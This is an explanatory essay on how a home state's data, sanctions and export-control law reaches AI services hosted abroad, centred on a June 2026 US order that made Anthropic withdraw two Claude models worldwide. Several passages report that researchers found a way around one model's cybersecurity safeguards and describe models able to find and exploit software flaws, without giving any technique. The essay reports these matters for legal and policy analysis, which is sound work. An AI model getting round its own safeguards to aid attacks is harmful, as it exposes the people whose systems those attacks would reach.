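# Extraterritorial jurisdiction over AI services and its consequences for international oversight

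## How a home state can reach an AI service hosted abroad

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's claim to make or enforce law over persons, things or conduct outside its territory. For most of its history, states applied it to crimes, ships, cartels and bank transfers. It now matters for artificial intelligence because American companies run most of the frontier AI services (those built on the most capable models) that people use in other countries. A hospital in Lyon may contract with an Irish subsidiary and send its questions to a computer in Frankfurt, but still depend on a parent company subject to US law.

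The home state is the state whose law governs the parent company, and the host state is where the service runs or where people use it. As a home state, the United States can legally order a provider to hand over data or to stop serving a customer, a country or all foreigners. In June 2026 an order to stop service led Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw two models worldwide.

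This raises three questions for other governments. The first is whether they can rely on getting access to models for testing. The British government's AI Security Institute examines advanced models by agreement with their developers, but such an agreement offers little assurance if a developer's home government can order the company to withhold a model. The second is whether a ministry or hospital that builds its work around a foreign model can count on still having it next month. The third is whether several states can run a common safety regime when one of them has legal authority over most of the companies involved.

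### Making law and enforcing it

International lawyers divide jurisdiction by what the state is doing, and different rules govern each category. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets out the usual three: jurisdiction to prescribe, the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct; jurisdiction to adjudicate, the authority to apply that law, mainly through courts; and jurisdiction to enforce, the authority to compel compliance.

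The accepted grounds for making law are fairly broad. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential private summary of the law, says a state may regulate conduct, people and things within its territory; its own nationals, including companies, wherever they are; and conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect at home. A state may also regulate some conduct by foreigners abroad that threatens its security. The later Restatement (Fourth), excerpted in H2O's open casebook entry *United States v. Campbell*, gives espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency as examples.

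An American AI provider falls under the nationality ground wherever its computers are. The United States could also claim jurisdiction based on effects or security if someone used a model in another country to attack American networks. None of the listed grounds depends on where a thing was made, which makes it awkward to claim jurisdiction over an American chip in a foreign data centre. The Restatement (Fourth) bases all the grounds on a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, and Ryngaert regrets that the drafters did not define the phrase further. He asks, for instance, whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account is enough of a connection.

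A state has much less freedom to enforce its law abroad than to apply it to foreign conduct. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, ruling on a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, held in *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless a rule permits it. The same judgment left states largely free to apply their law at home to events elsewhere.

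American agents may not enter a data centre in Frankfurt and shut it down, but the United States can order a company's officers in San Francisco or Seattle to have it shut down. The officers face penalties at home if they ignore the order, and the company can carry it out remotely with its own passwords. Where a provider can control machines remotely, enforcement at home takes effect abroad without any foreign official entering the host state. The *Lotus* distinction between enforcement at home and enforcement abroad therefore gives the host state very little basis for objecting.

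International law restrains American courts less than a host state might hope. They presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, and they must apply a statute even when it cannot be reconciled with international law. The older Restatement treated reasonableness, which means weighing the other state's interests against one's own, as a duty under international law. The newer one treats it only as a way of interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert calls the change parochial but concedes that too few states had ever followed the duty for it to become binding. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the idea in *Wood Pulp*, a 1988 cartel case. A host state may well be right that an order is unreasonable and still have no rule that an American judge must apply.

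### Four ways to run a model abroad

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that runs on specialised chips. Offering it as a service also takes an interface, user accounts, encryption keys, updates and engineers on call. A foreign-hosted deployment is a model running on computers outside the provider's home state. Such deployments differ mainly in who holds the other parts of the service.

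In an ordinary commercial arrangement, the American company holds all of them. It serves its interface from a European data centre, perhaps because a customer wants its data to stay in Europe, and manages the whole service from the United States.

A sovereign cloud puts some parts of a service under local control while the American parent company keeps ownership. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes the main offers, which now cover AI services as well as storage and computing. EU residents operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, and Amazon governs it separately from its other regions. Microsoft has promised European oversight of its European operations, customer-held encryption keys, and a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if an order forced Microsoft to stop providing services.

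An American company can go further and let a local partner run the system on isolated machines. Google, for example, offers clouds run by a local operator in the customer's region, and an "air-gapped" version with no connection to outside networks. The American company then need not see any users' queries, but it still supplies the weights and new versions of the model.

A locally owned provider can also avoid depending on an American operator by running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained weights so that anyone can run a copy. The provider will usually still need American chips. India has built a national programme that allocates subsidised computing and funds Indian language models, partly to reduce its dependence on foreign infrastructure, but *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) finds that American chips and tools are still central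 to it. Chavez argues that the Trump administration's offer of "sovereign AI" to its partners is similar, because the partner decides how to configure and govern the system at the point of use, while the underlying chips, leading models and cloud infrastructure stay American.

### Cutoff orders and data orders

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, presented a package of laws meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. At the same press conference she singled out the CLOUD Act, which concerns access to data. Chavez sees this as an example of confusing the power to obtain data with the power to shut off a service.

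A cutoff order requires a provider to stop a service, and either of two US statutes can authorise it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, forbid dealings with designated people and organisations. The Treasury administers the resulting sanctions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before American technology goes to particular places or users, or is put to particular uses.

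A data order makes a provider disclose data it controls. In criminal investigations, American authorities use the Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act of 2018 extended to data stored abroad. For intelligence, they have used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel American communications providers to cooperate in surveillance of foreigners outside the United States, according to EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026). Section 702 needs no separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and it lapsed on 12 June 2026 when Congress failed to renew it. But a federal court authorises the programme a year at a time, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and Chavez wrote in July that collection under existing certifications continues into 2027. American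 agencies can also tap foreign networks under an executive order, without a provider's help.

Distinguishing between the home state's powers matters because the defences against them differ. If only the customer holds the encryption key, a data order yields only encrypted files, but the key doesn't help when the service is cut off. A backup copy of the code in Switzerland may help with a cutoff but doesn't protect confidentiality. Neither defence addresses a provider that changes its terms for its own reasons, as SpaceX did when it limited Ukraine's use of Starlink without any order from the US government.

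### Control, person, item

Data orders depend on who controls the data, sanctions on the person, and export controls on the item. Chavez's shorter formula, that the switch follows American inputs and the long arm follows the data, is nearly right, but it treats sanctions and export controls as one switch. The difference is clearest for a foreign subsidiary, which is a separate company under the host state's law, because that separation matters to a different degree under each rule.

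Hosting a service abroad hardly matters for data orders. The amended Stored Communications Act, in the official text on govinfo, requires a provider to disclose material in its "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored inside or outside the United States. Files held by a subsidiary in Dublin are still covered if engineers at the parent company can open them. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a paper from the law firm CMS, makes the stronger claim that the Act applies to any local entity with an American parent and to any European company that sells to customers in the United States.

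Other countries take much the same approach. In September 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order for OVH, a French cloud company, to produce account data held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. The order relied on OVH's Canadian subsidiary. *Clarifying The Law On Digital And AI Sovereignty* (Bernier, 2026) points out that the subsidiary had technical access to data the parent held. The court accepted that the subsidiary had sufficient control over its parent's data. OVH has challenged the decision.

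Whether sanctions apply depends on who is acting. The emergency powers statute, also on govinfo, covers persons and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) applies its sanctions to all "U.S. persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents anywhere, anyone inside the country, and companies incorporated there together with their foreign branches. Foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies, must comply only under certain programmes, including those on Iran and North Korea. The Cuba rules, in OFAC's *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States*, go further and cover any organisation that Americans own or control.

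In principle, then, the French subsidiary of an American AI company could keep serving a customer sanctioned by the United States under most other programmes, but only without its parent's help. OFAC forbids U.S. persons, wherever they are, to approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreign company's transaction if they could not lawfully carry it out themselves. Without its parent's model, account system or engineers, an AI subsidiary has little to sell. The statute also makes it unlawful to "cause a violation", so a subsidiary that secretly relied on its parent would itself risk liability.

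This rule has affected the International Criminal Court in The Hague as a customer. After the United States sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. According to Chavez, the company later corrected that testimony, after reporting indicated that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. A customer in that position is unlikely to win a suit in an American court, because the statute protects anyone who obeys an order under it in good faith. The statute does bar the president from restricting trade in "information or informational materials", such as publications, films and news feeds. Congress last rewrote that exemption in 1994, and its text does not settle whether a chatbot's answers qualify.

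Export controls depend on what an item is and where it came from, not on the company's nationality or its access to files. In *Part 734*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over American-origin items "wherever located". It also claims authority over foreign-made goods, software and technology if controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value. That share is usually 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few heavily restricted destinations, and for some items any amount is enough. The rules also cover certain foreign products made with American technology or software. Sending any of these items from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", which may need a licence just as the original shipment did.

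Separate incorporation therefore gives the subsidiary no advantage. Its chips and the American model it stores remain American items after delivery. Items under the regulations do not always need an export licence, but one can become necessary later. If Commerce puts a customer on its Entity List of restricted parties after a sale, the new licence requirement also applies to software keys issued afterwards, including keys that only renew an existing software licence. Obeying the host state's law does not excuse breaking the American rule, or vice versa, so a subsidiary facing contradictory commands has to breach one of them.

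The regulations have gaps. They exclude published software, which on a plain reading includes published model weights, though not the chips that run them. The definition of an export also does not fit AI services well. It covers shipping or transmitting an item out of the country, and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner. A person in Paris who queries a model in Virginia receives an answer but not the model, so it is far from obvious that anything controlled has left the country.

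For the four arrangements the rules come out roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Data orders | Sanctions | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company serves its interface from a European data centre | Reach any customer data the company can open | Bind the company directly | Cover the model and American chips |
| American-owned sovereign cloud with local staff | Reach what the parent can obtain; customer-held keys reduce it | Bind the parent, and the subsidiary under some programmes | Cover the model, its updates and American chips |
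| Local partner runs an American model on isolated machines | Find little at the American company; the partner may have American ties of its own | Bind the American supplier, not the partner | Cover the installed copy, new keys and American chips |
| Local company runs an open-weight model on American chips | Have no American operator to address, though a local one selling in the United States may be in reach | Bind American suppliers | Cover the chips, not the published weights |

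Local ownership and local staff considerably change the home state's reach under data and sanctions law, but hardly affect its reach under export controls. Yet its claim under export controls looks the weakest in international law, because a chip's origin is not an accepted ground of jurisdiction. This weakness has limited practical effect. BIS cannot seize a chip in Paris, and its own rules direct officials abroad to respect the host's laws as far as possible, but it can refuse licences for future chip exports.

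### Why the power gathers in one place

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces this kind of power to the way economic networks grow. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, a service gains value as more people join it, and firms at the centre learn faster than firms at the edge. As a result, most traffic passes through a few hubs, which were built for commercial reasons and are mostly in rich countries, above all the United States. Farrell and Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" for what happens when a state uses a hub against others, which it can do if it has legal authority over the hub and suitable domestic institutions.

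They distinguish two ways of doing it. In the "panopticon effect", the state uses the hub to gather information about those who depend on it. In the "chokepoint effect", the state limits or penalises their use of the hub. The first corresponds closely to data orders and the second to cutoff orders, and Chavez also draws on the distinction.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the scholars who made interdependence a subject in international relations, are among the theory's opponents. They expected several competing hubs and thought that imbalances would shrink as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that the imbalances have grown in finance and communications, though they exempt ordinary commodity markets, where many suppliers compete and nobody needs a shared network. AI is partly like these markets and partly like finance and communications. A customer can switch models far more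 easily than a bank can leave SWIFT, the messaging system on which international payments depend, and an open-weight model can run on a local machine without going through a hub. But advanced chips, large clouds and the few most capable models are much more like SWIFT.

They also predicted limits on what the United States could do, based on their case studies. They found that when the United States and its allies agreed, they could both monitor financial messaging and exclude other states from it. On the internet, the United States could monitor without anyone's consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off. Seven years later, it found such an institution for AI services in export control law. According to Chavez, the order to Anthropic was the first time the government had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market, and the order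 applied to allies as well.

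## The June 2026 order that withdrew two AI models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such use and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that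 a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the US government had approved the release.

Within three days the government was trying to undo the release. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

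At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by Bloomberg in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the export regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore covered a ministry in Paris, a Canadian programmer on a work visa in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and a customer's later lawsuit alleged that the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

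The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening and left its other models running. A provider that already verified its customers' identities could have obeyed the order by cutting off only foreigners, and American customers would have had much less reason to object. As it was, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter that weekend asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

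Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The German government could not use Mythos 5, even though German employees of listed American companies now could. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

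The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in both models and deal with them, to help officials draw up procedures for later releases, and to tell them about any malicious use it found, according to a Politico report quoted in 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return*. Anthropic also announced that it would give designated US officials early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. It had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often. The company made all these commitments to its home government, and none gave a host state notice of a future withdrawal or a say in one.

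Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations. The licence requirement no longer applied, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its other domestic and international partners.

### A licence requirement sent by letter

Most export controls are public rules. The Commerce Department lists the items it controls, and exporters look up whether a shipment needs a licence. BIS, the department's export control bureau, can also use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a regulation.

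BIS had used such letters for years, mostly against China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it has sent them fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring licences for sales to particular customers that might be involved in weapons programmes. Public restrictions often followed. A letter works well for controlling particular sales because it can stop a shipment within hours, but it is much less suited to regulating a product on general sale. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

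S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had defended the procedure at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing. He said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. Commerce could therefore cut off every foreign customer by itself, even though an application to let one of them back in would ordinarily go to those three departments as well.

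Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Foreign customers may also dislike the practice because they have no right to see letters addressed to American companies. In June, a hospital in Lyon would have had to rely on Anthropic's summary of the letter until Bloomberg published the text four days later.

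### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick cited two legal grounds: section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, on foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses both. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power over emerging technologies.

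Section 4817, whose text is on FindLaw, requires federal agencies to identify the technologies through an interagency process led by the president. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in America, and whether controls would slow its spread abroad. They must also include a period for public notice and comment. The commerce secretary then controls exports of the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out this process.

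The second stage helps the government more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It expressly permits interim controls, such as telling a particular person that an export needs a licence, so Congress foresaw that Commerce might begin with a letter. An interim measure would also arguably be pointless if it had to wait for months of consultation. But on a plain reading, the letter is a way of controlling technology that the agencies have already identified, and the government has not pointed to any such finding about Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the process and, if it hadn't, on what basis it could bypass it. Kessler's testimony covered the procedure for sending letters and does not answer the members'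 question about how the models had come within the statute at all.

The section also directs the secretary of state to propose each identified technology to the multilateral export control regimes, the groups in which the United States and other supplier countries agree on common lists. If a regime has not adopted the proposal within three years, the agency may decide whether national security warrants keeping a unilateral control. Congress therefore expected the United States to seek its allies' agreement on emerging-technology controls, whereas the June order applied the control to those allies.

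The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* has a narrower subject. Under it, BIS may require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence use, in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in two embargo groups. The listed users include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The regulation defines "use" as developing, producing, operating or maintaining listed military items in support of such an organisation, which would not obviously include finding flaws in a bank's software.

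There is still a case for applying this rule worldwide. The regulation covers diversion as well as direct sales, and it applies to the named users "wherever located". An officer of Chinese military intelligence can open an account through a company in Singapore or Dublin, and Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners or one foreigner from another. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding a risk, but it finds no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The diversion argument would also justify restricting American companies, which the order did not do, since a foreign spy could use a front company in Delaware as easily as one in Dublin.

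Invoking this regulation made the licensing process nearly useless to allies. Lutnick explained in the letter how Anthropic could apply for licences, but officials must review applications under the regulation "with a presumption of denial". That presumption makes sense for a shipment to the GRU, but on its face it would also have applied to a request to let a British hospital use Fable 5. Access returned through negotiation with Lutnick instead.

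### Whether a model is technology

Both grounds apply only to things that export law controls. The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of a commodity, software or other technology, and the regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". Information therefore qualifies only if it is needed for some other item. Blueprints for a jet engine, for example, are controlled technology because building the engine requires them. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick did not say which controlled items Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed for. The regulations list "models" as an example of technology, but that word dates from 1996 or earlier and has nothing to do with AI.

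Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things the government might have been controlling: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model. Rozenshtein, a law professor who has worked in the Justice Department's national security division, called the legal authority "plausible" three days after the order, before Bloomberg had published the letter. Its plausibility depends a good deal on which of the three is meant.

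A control fits the weights best, because anyone who obtains them can run a copy with enough computing power. But when people use Fable 5 over the internet, the weights stay on the provider's servers. A control on weights would therefore not have affected ordinary foreign customers and would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. On 26 June the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5. It thus soon dropped the application of its order that had the strongest legal basis, while it kept Fable 5 from the public abroad, where the legal basis was much weaker.

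The case for controlling a model's outputs is stronger than it first appears. If a model writes code that someone needs to operate a controlled hacking tool, that code may itself be information necessary for the use of a controlled item. Sending it to a foreigner would then be an ordinary export, and the government would not need to argue that access to the model is one. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick did not rely on this theory. The letter imposed a licence requirement on the two named models, but it did not mention outputs or identify any controlled item that those outputs would help someone make or use. A total ban would also be hard to justify on the basis of outputs. Most people were asking Fable 5 for help with spreadsheets and essays, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous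 answers from the rest.

### Whether using a model is exporting it

The order cut off access to the models. For years BIS had told companies that supplying computing power or software over the internet was not an export. It said so in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering companies' questions about how the regulations apply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that letting customers store data and run programs on remote computers fell outside the regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). In a second opinion in 2011, BIS reasoned that a cloud provider does not need a licence to let foreign technicians maintain its system, because the provider ships no controlled goods, software or technology (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013). BIS restated its earlier position when a company asked about online stores whose customers use an application in the cloud without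 downloading it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014).

The 2014 case closely resembles Fable 5. In both, a subscriber types a request into a program running on someone else's computer and gets back a result, but never receives the program. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on the opinions and that BIS still posts them on its website.

The opinions have limits, some of which favour the government. The first gave only BIS's position, and the bureau warned that the Treasury might restrict cloud services to sanctioned customers even where BIS did not. The 2011 opinion covered technicians' access to customers' content. According to Learn Export Compliance, a foreigner who gained access to other controlled software or technology could still need a licence. That fits the distinction between Anthropic's engineers and its customers. BIS was considering services that ran customers'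 programs or ordinary applications, not a system that can itself write an attack. A judge might accept that difference, but it concerns how dangerous the service is, whereas the opinions depended on whether the provider had transferred anything.

The order also faced a legal difficulty inside the United States. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner there can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not one either. A user of Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its source code. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that if using the model is therefore not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign users living in the United States.

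The government's best reply may be that enough access to a model gives away the technology even if no one sees the weights, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of using it to copy its models' abilities. The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a chat session a controlled release.

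Congress has also acted as though existing law does not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The Senate had not passed it when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought BIS needed new authority to do what Lutnick assumed it could already do. A pending bill is modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass laws to clarify existing authority rather than add to it. But together with three opinions that BIS never withdrew, it suggests that the government's reading was new, and the government first used that reading in an emergency letter to one firm.

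### The rule the administration had dropped

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration had tried a more conventional approach with its AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the control list for the first time and capped exports of advanced chips by country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". According to Mayer Brown, the practical result is a policy of not enforcing it.

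The abandoned rule was in some respects milder than the June order. It was public and applied to any company whose models met its terms. Its controls on weights would have restricted where an American developer could install a copy of its model, but someone in Paris could still have sent questions to a model in Virginia. The June order applied to two products of one company, and it covered that person in Paris. It did so without a published classification for AI models, because the administration had dropped the one for weights along with the rest of the rule.

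Commerce could instead have used a temporary category on its control list, which Mayer Brown suggests as a way to tell all developers which technical features concern the government. The Harvard Law Review essay finds sanctions law an even weaker basis, although the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. The sanctions statute protects trade in informational materials, the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter, and the existing emergency order on foreign technology threats was designed for imports. No single American statute plainly authorises officials to stop everyone abroad from using a commercial chatbot. This did not delay the withdrawal in June, because Anthropic obeyed the letter within hours.

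### The government's reasons and the suspicion of a grudge

Officials gave several explanations for the order that are hard to reconcile. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that the models would reach military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The official who spoke to Axios on the day of the order said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the order was a last resort after Anthropic had refused to fix a grave weakness or withdraw the product. Semafor had reported another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

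Each reason would justify a different order. If the problem was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, the order should have cut off Americans too and left out Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design. If the government wanted time to protect its own systems, a short delay for everyone would have worked better than a ban on foreigners. A fear of diversion abroad best explains both the order's scope and how it was lifted, because the more dangerous model came back first, to a list of American institutions. A ban based on that fear also excludes the most people with no link to the threat.

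Anthropic replied on the evening of the order that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It said the software flaws involved were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later tested several of those models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. These claims all come from Anthropic, and the government has published no technical assessment to compare them with. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and referred questions about the analysis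 to the center.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the process used for this order did not meet that standard. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay that also asked for protection against political favouritism.

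Many observers suspected another kind of favouritism. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal court has ruled that the Pentagon's measures were retaliation that violated the First Amendment. That ruling did not concern the export order, which another department issued, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein also cited reports that the government planned no similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. If Anthropic's tests are right, several competing products that stayed on sale had the same fault.

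Some of the evidence points the other way. Amazon, whose warning set off the episode, is one of Anthropic's main investors and had no obvious wish to see Anthropic's models withdrawn. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials had begun to worry about such models generally. However, OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and the administration says it ordered Anthropic to act only after the company had turned down a request. Nobody outside the government can determine the motive from this record. A published standard would have made the motive matter less, because anyone could then have compared Fable 5 with its competitors.

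### The Legion case

Anthropic never challenged the export order in court, but one of its customers sued. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives some likely reasons for the company's decision: it relies on federal contracts, was preparing to go public, and could hardly do so while investors feared the government might switch off its products again.

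On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers statute. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a freeze on enforcement in the meantime, because competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact".

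Legion also argued in its complaint that the model and its answers were informational materials, which the emergency powers statute exempts. The Harvard Law Review essay treats that exemption as a limit on sanctions but not on export controls. However, section 4817 forbids the commerce secretary to use it against technology "described in section 1702(b)", the provision containing the exemption. If a court accepted Legion's description of Fable 5, the first of Lutnick's two grounds would fail, and the government would have to defend a worldwide ban solely under the regulation on military intelligence.

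No court is known to have ruled on these questions. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, leaving no order to set aside. The government could therefore ask the judge to dismiss the suit as moot, although American courts make exceptions when officials could easily repeat what they have stopped doing. Legion could cite Kessler's comments in July to argue for such an exception. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary testing scheme in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Kessler answered that developers had now seen that the bureau could restrict who receives their models.

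## The view that the home state should keep its discretion

Kessler's answer to Bera reflects a view behind much of what the administration did in 2026. On this view, officials in the home state should decide, model by model, who abroad may have access and when, and should promise nothing in advance. Officials have defended this position in orders, letters and remarks to reporters, which together make a better argument than any one alone.

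The argument starts from what the models can do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications on its own. It gave the model to 50 organisations so they could find and patch holes in their software, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model. It was the first to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, mock networks that an attacker has to work through from start to finish, according to a post by Anthropic's Logan Graham quoted in Zvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

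Such a model is useful to attackers and defenders alike, but defenders need more time. A criminal who finds a hole in a bank's software can use it that afternoon, while the bank needs someone to write a patch, test it and install it on every machine. Officials who control the order of access can give defenders a head start, but not if they have already promised access to everyone.

They also want to secure American systems first, which was one of the reasons officials gave for the June order. A state has a duty to protect its own hospitals and power stations, and few allies would act differently if the models were theirs. But when Anthropic wanted to extend the Mythos preview to another 70 organisations, the White House objected partly on security grounds and partly because it doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second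 reason is weaker. It concerns who gets served first, and would put even a harmless foreign customer behind the US government.

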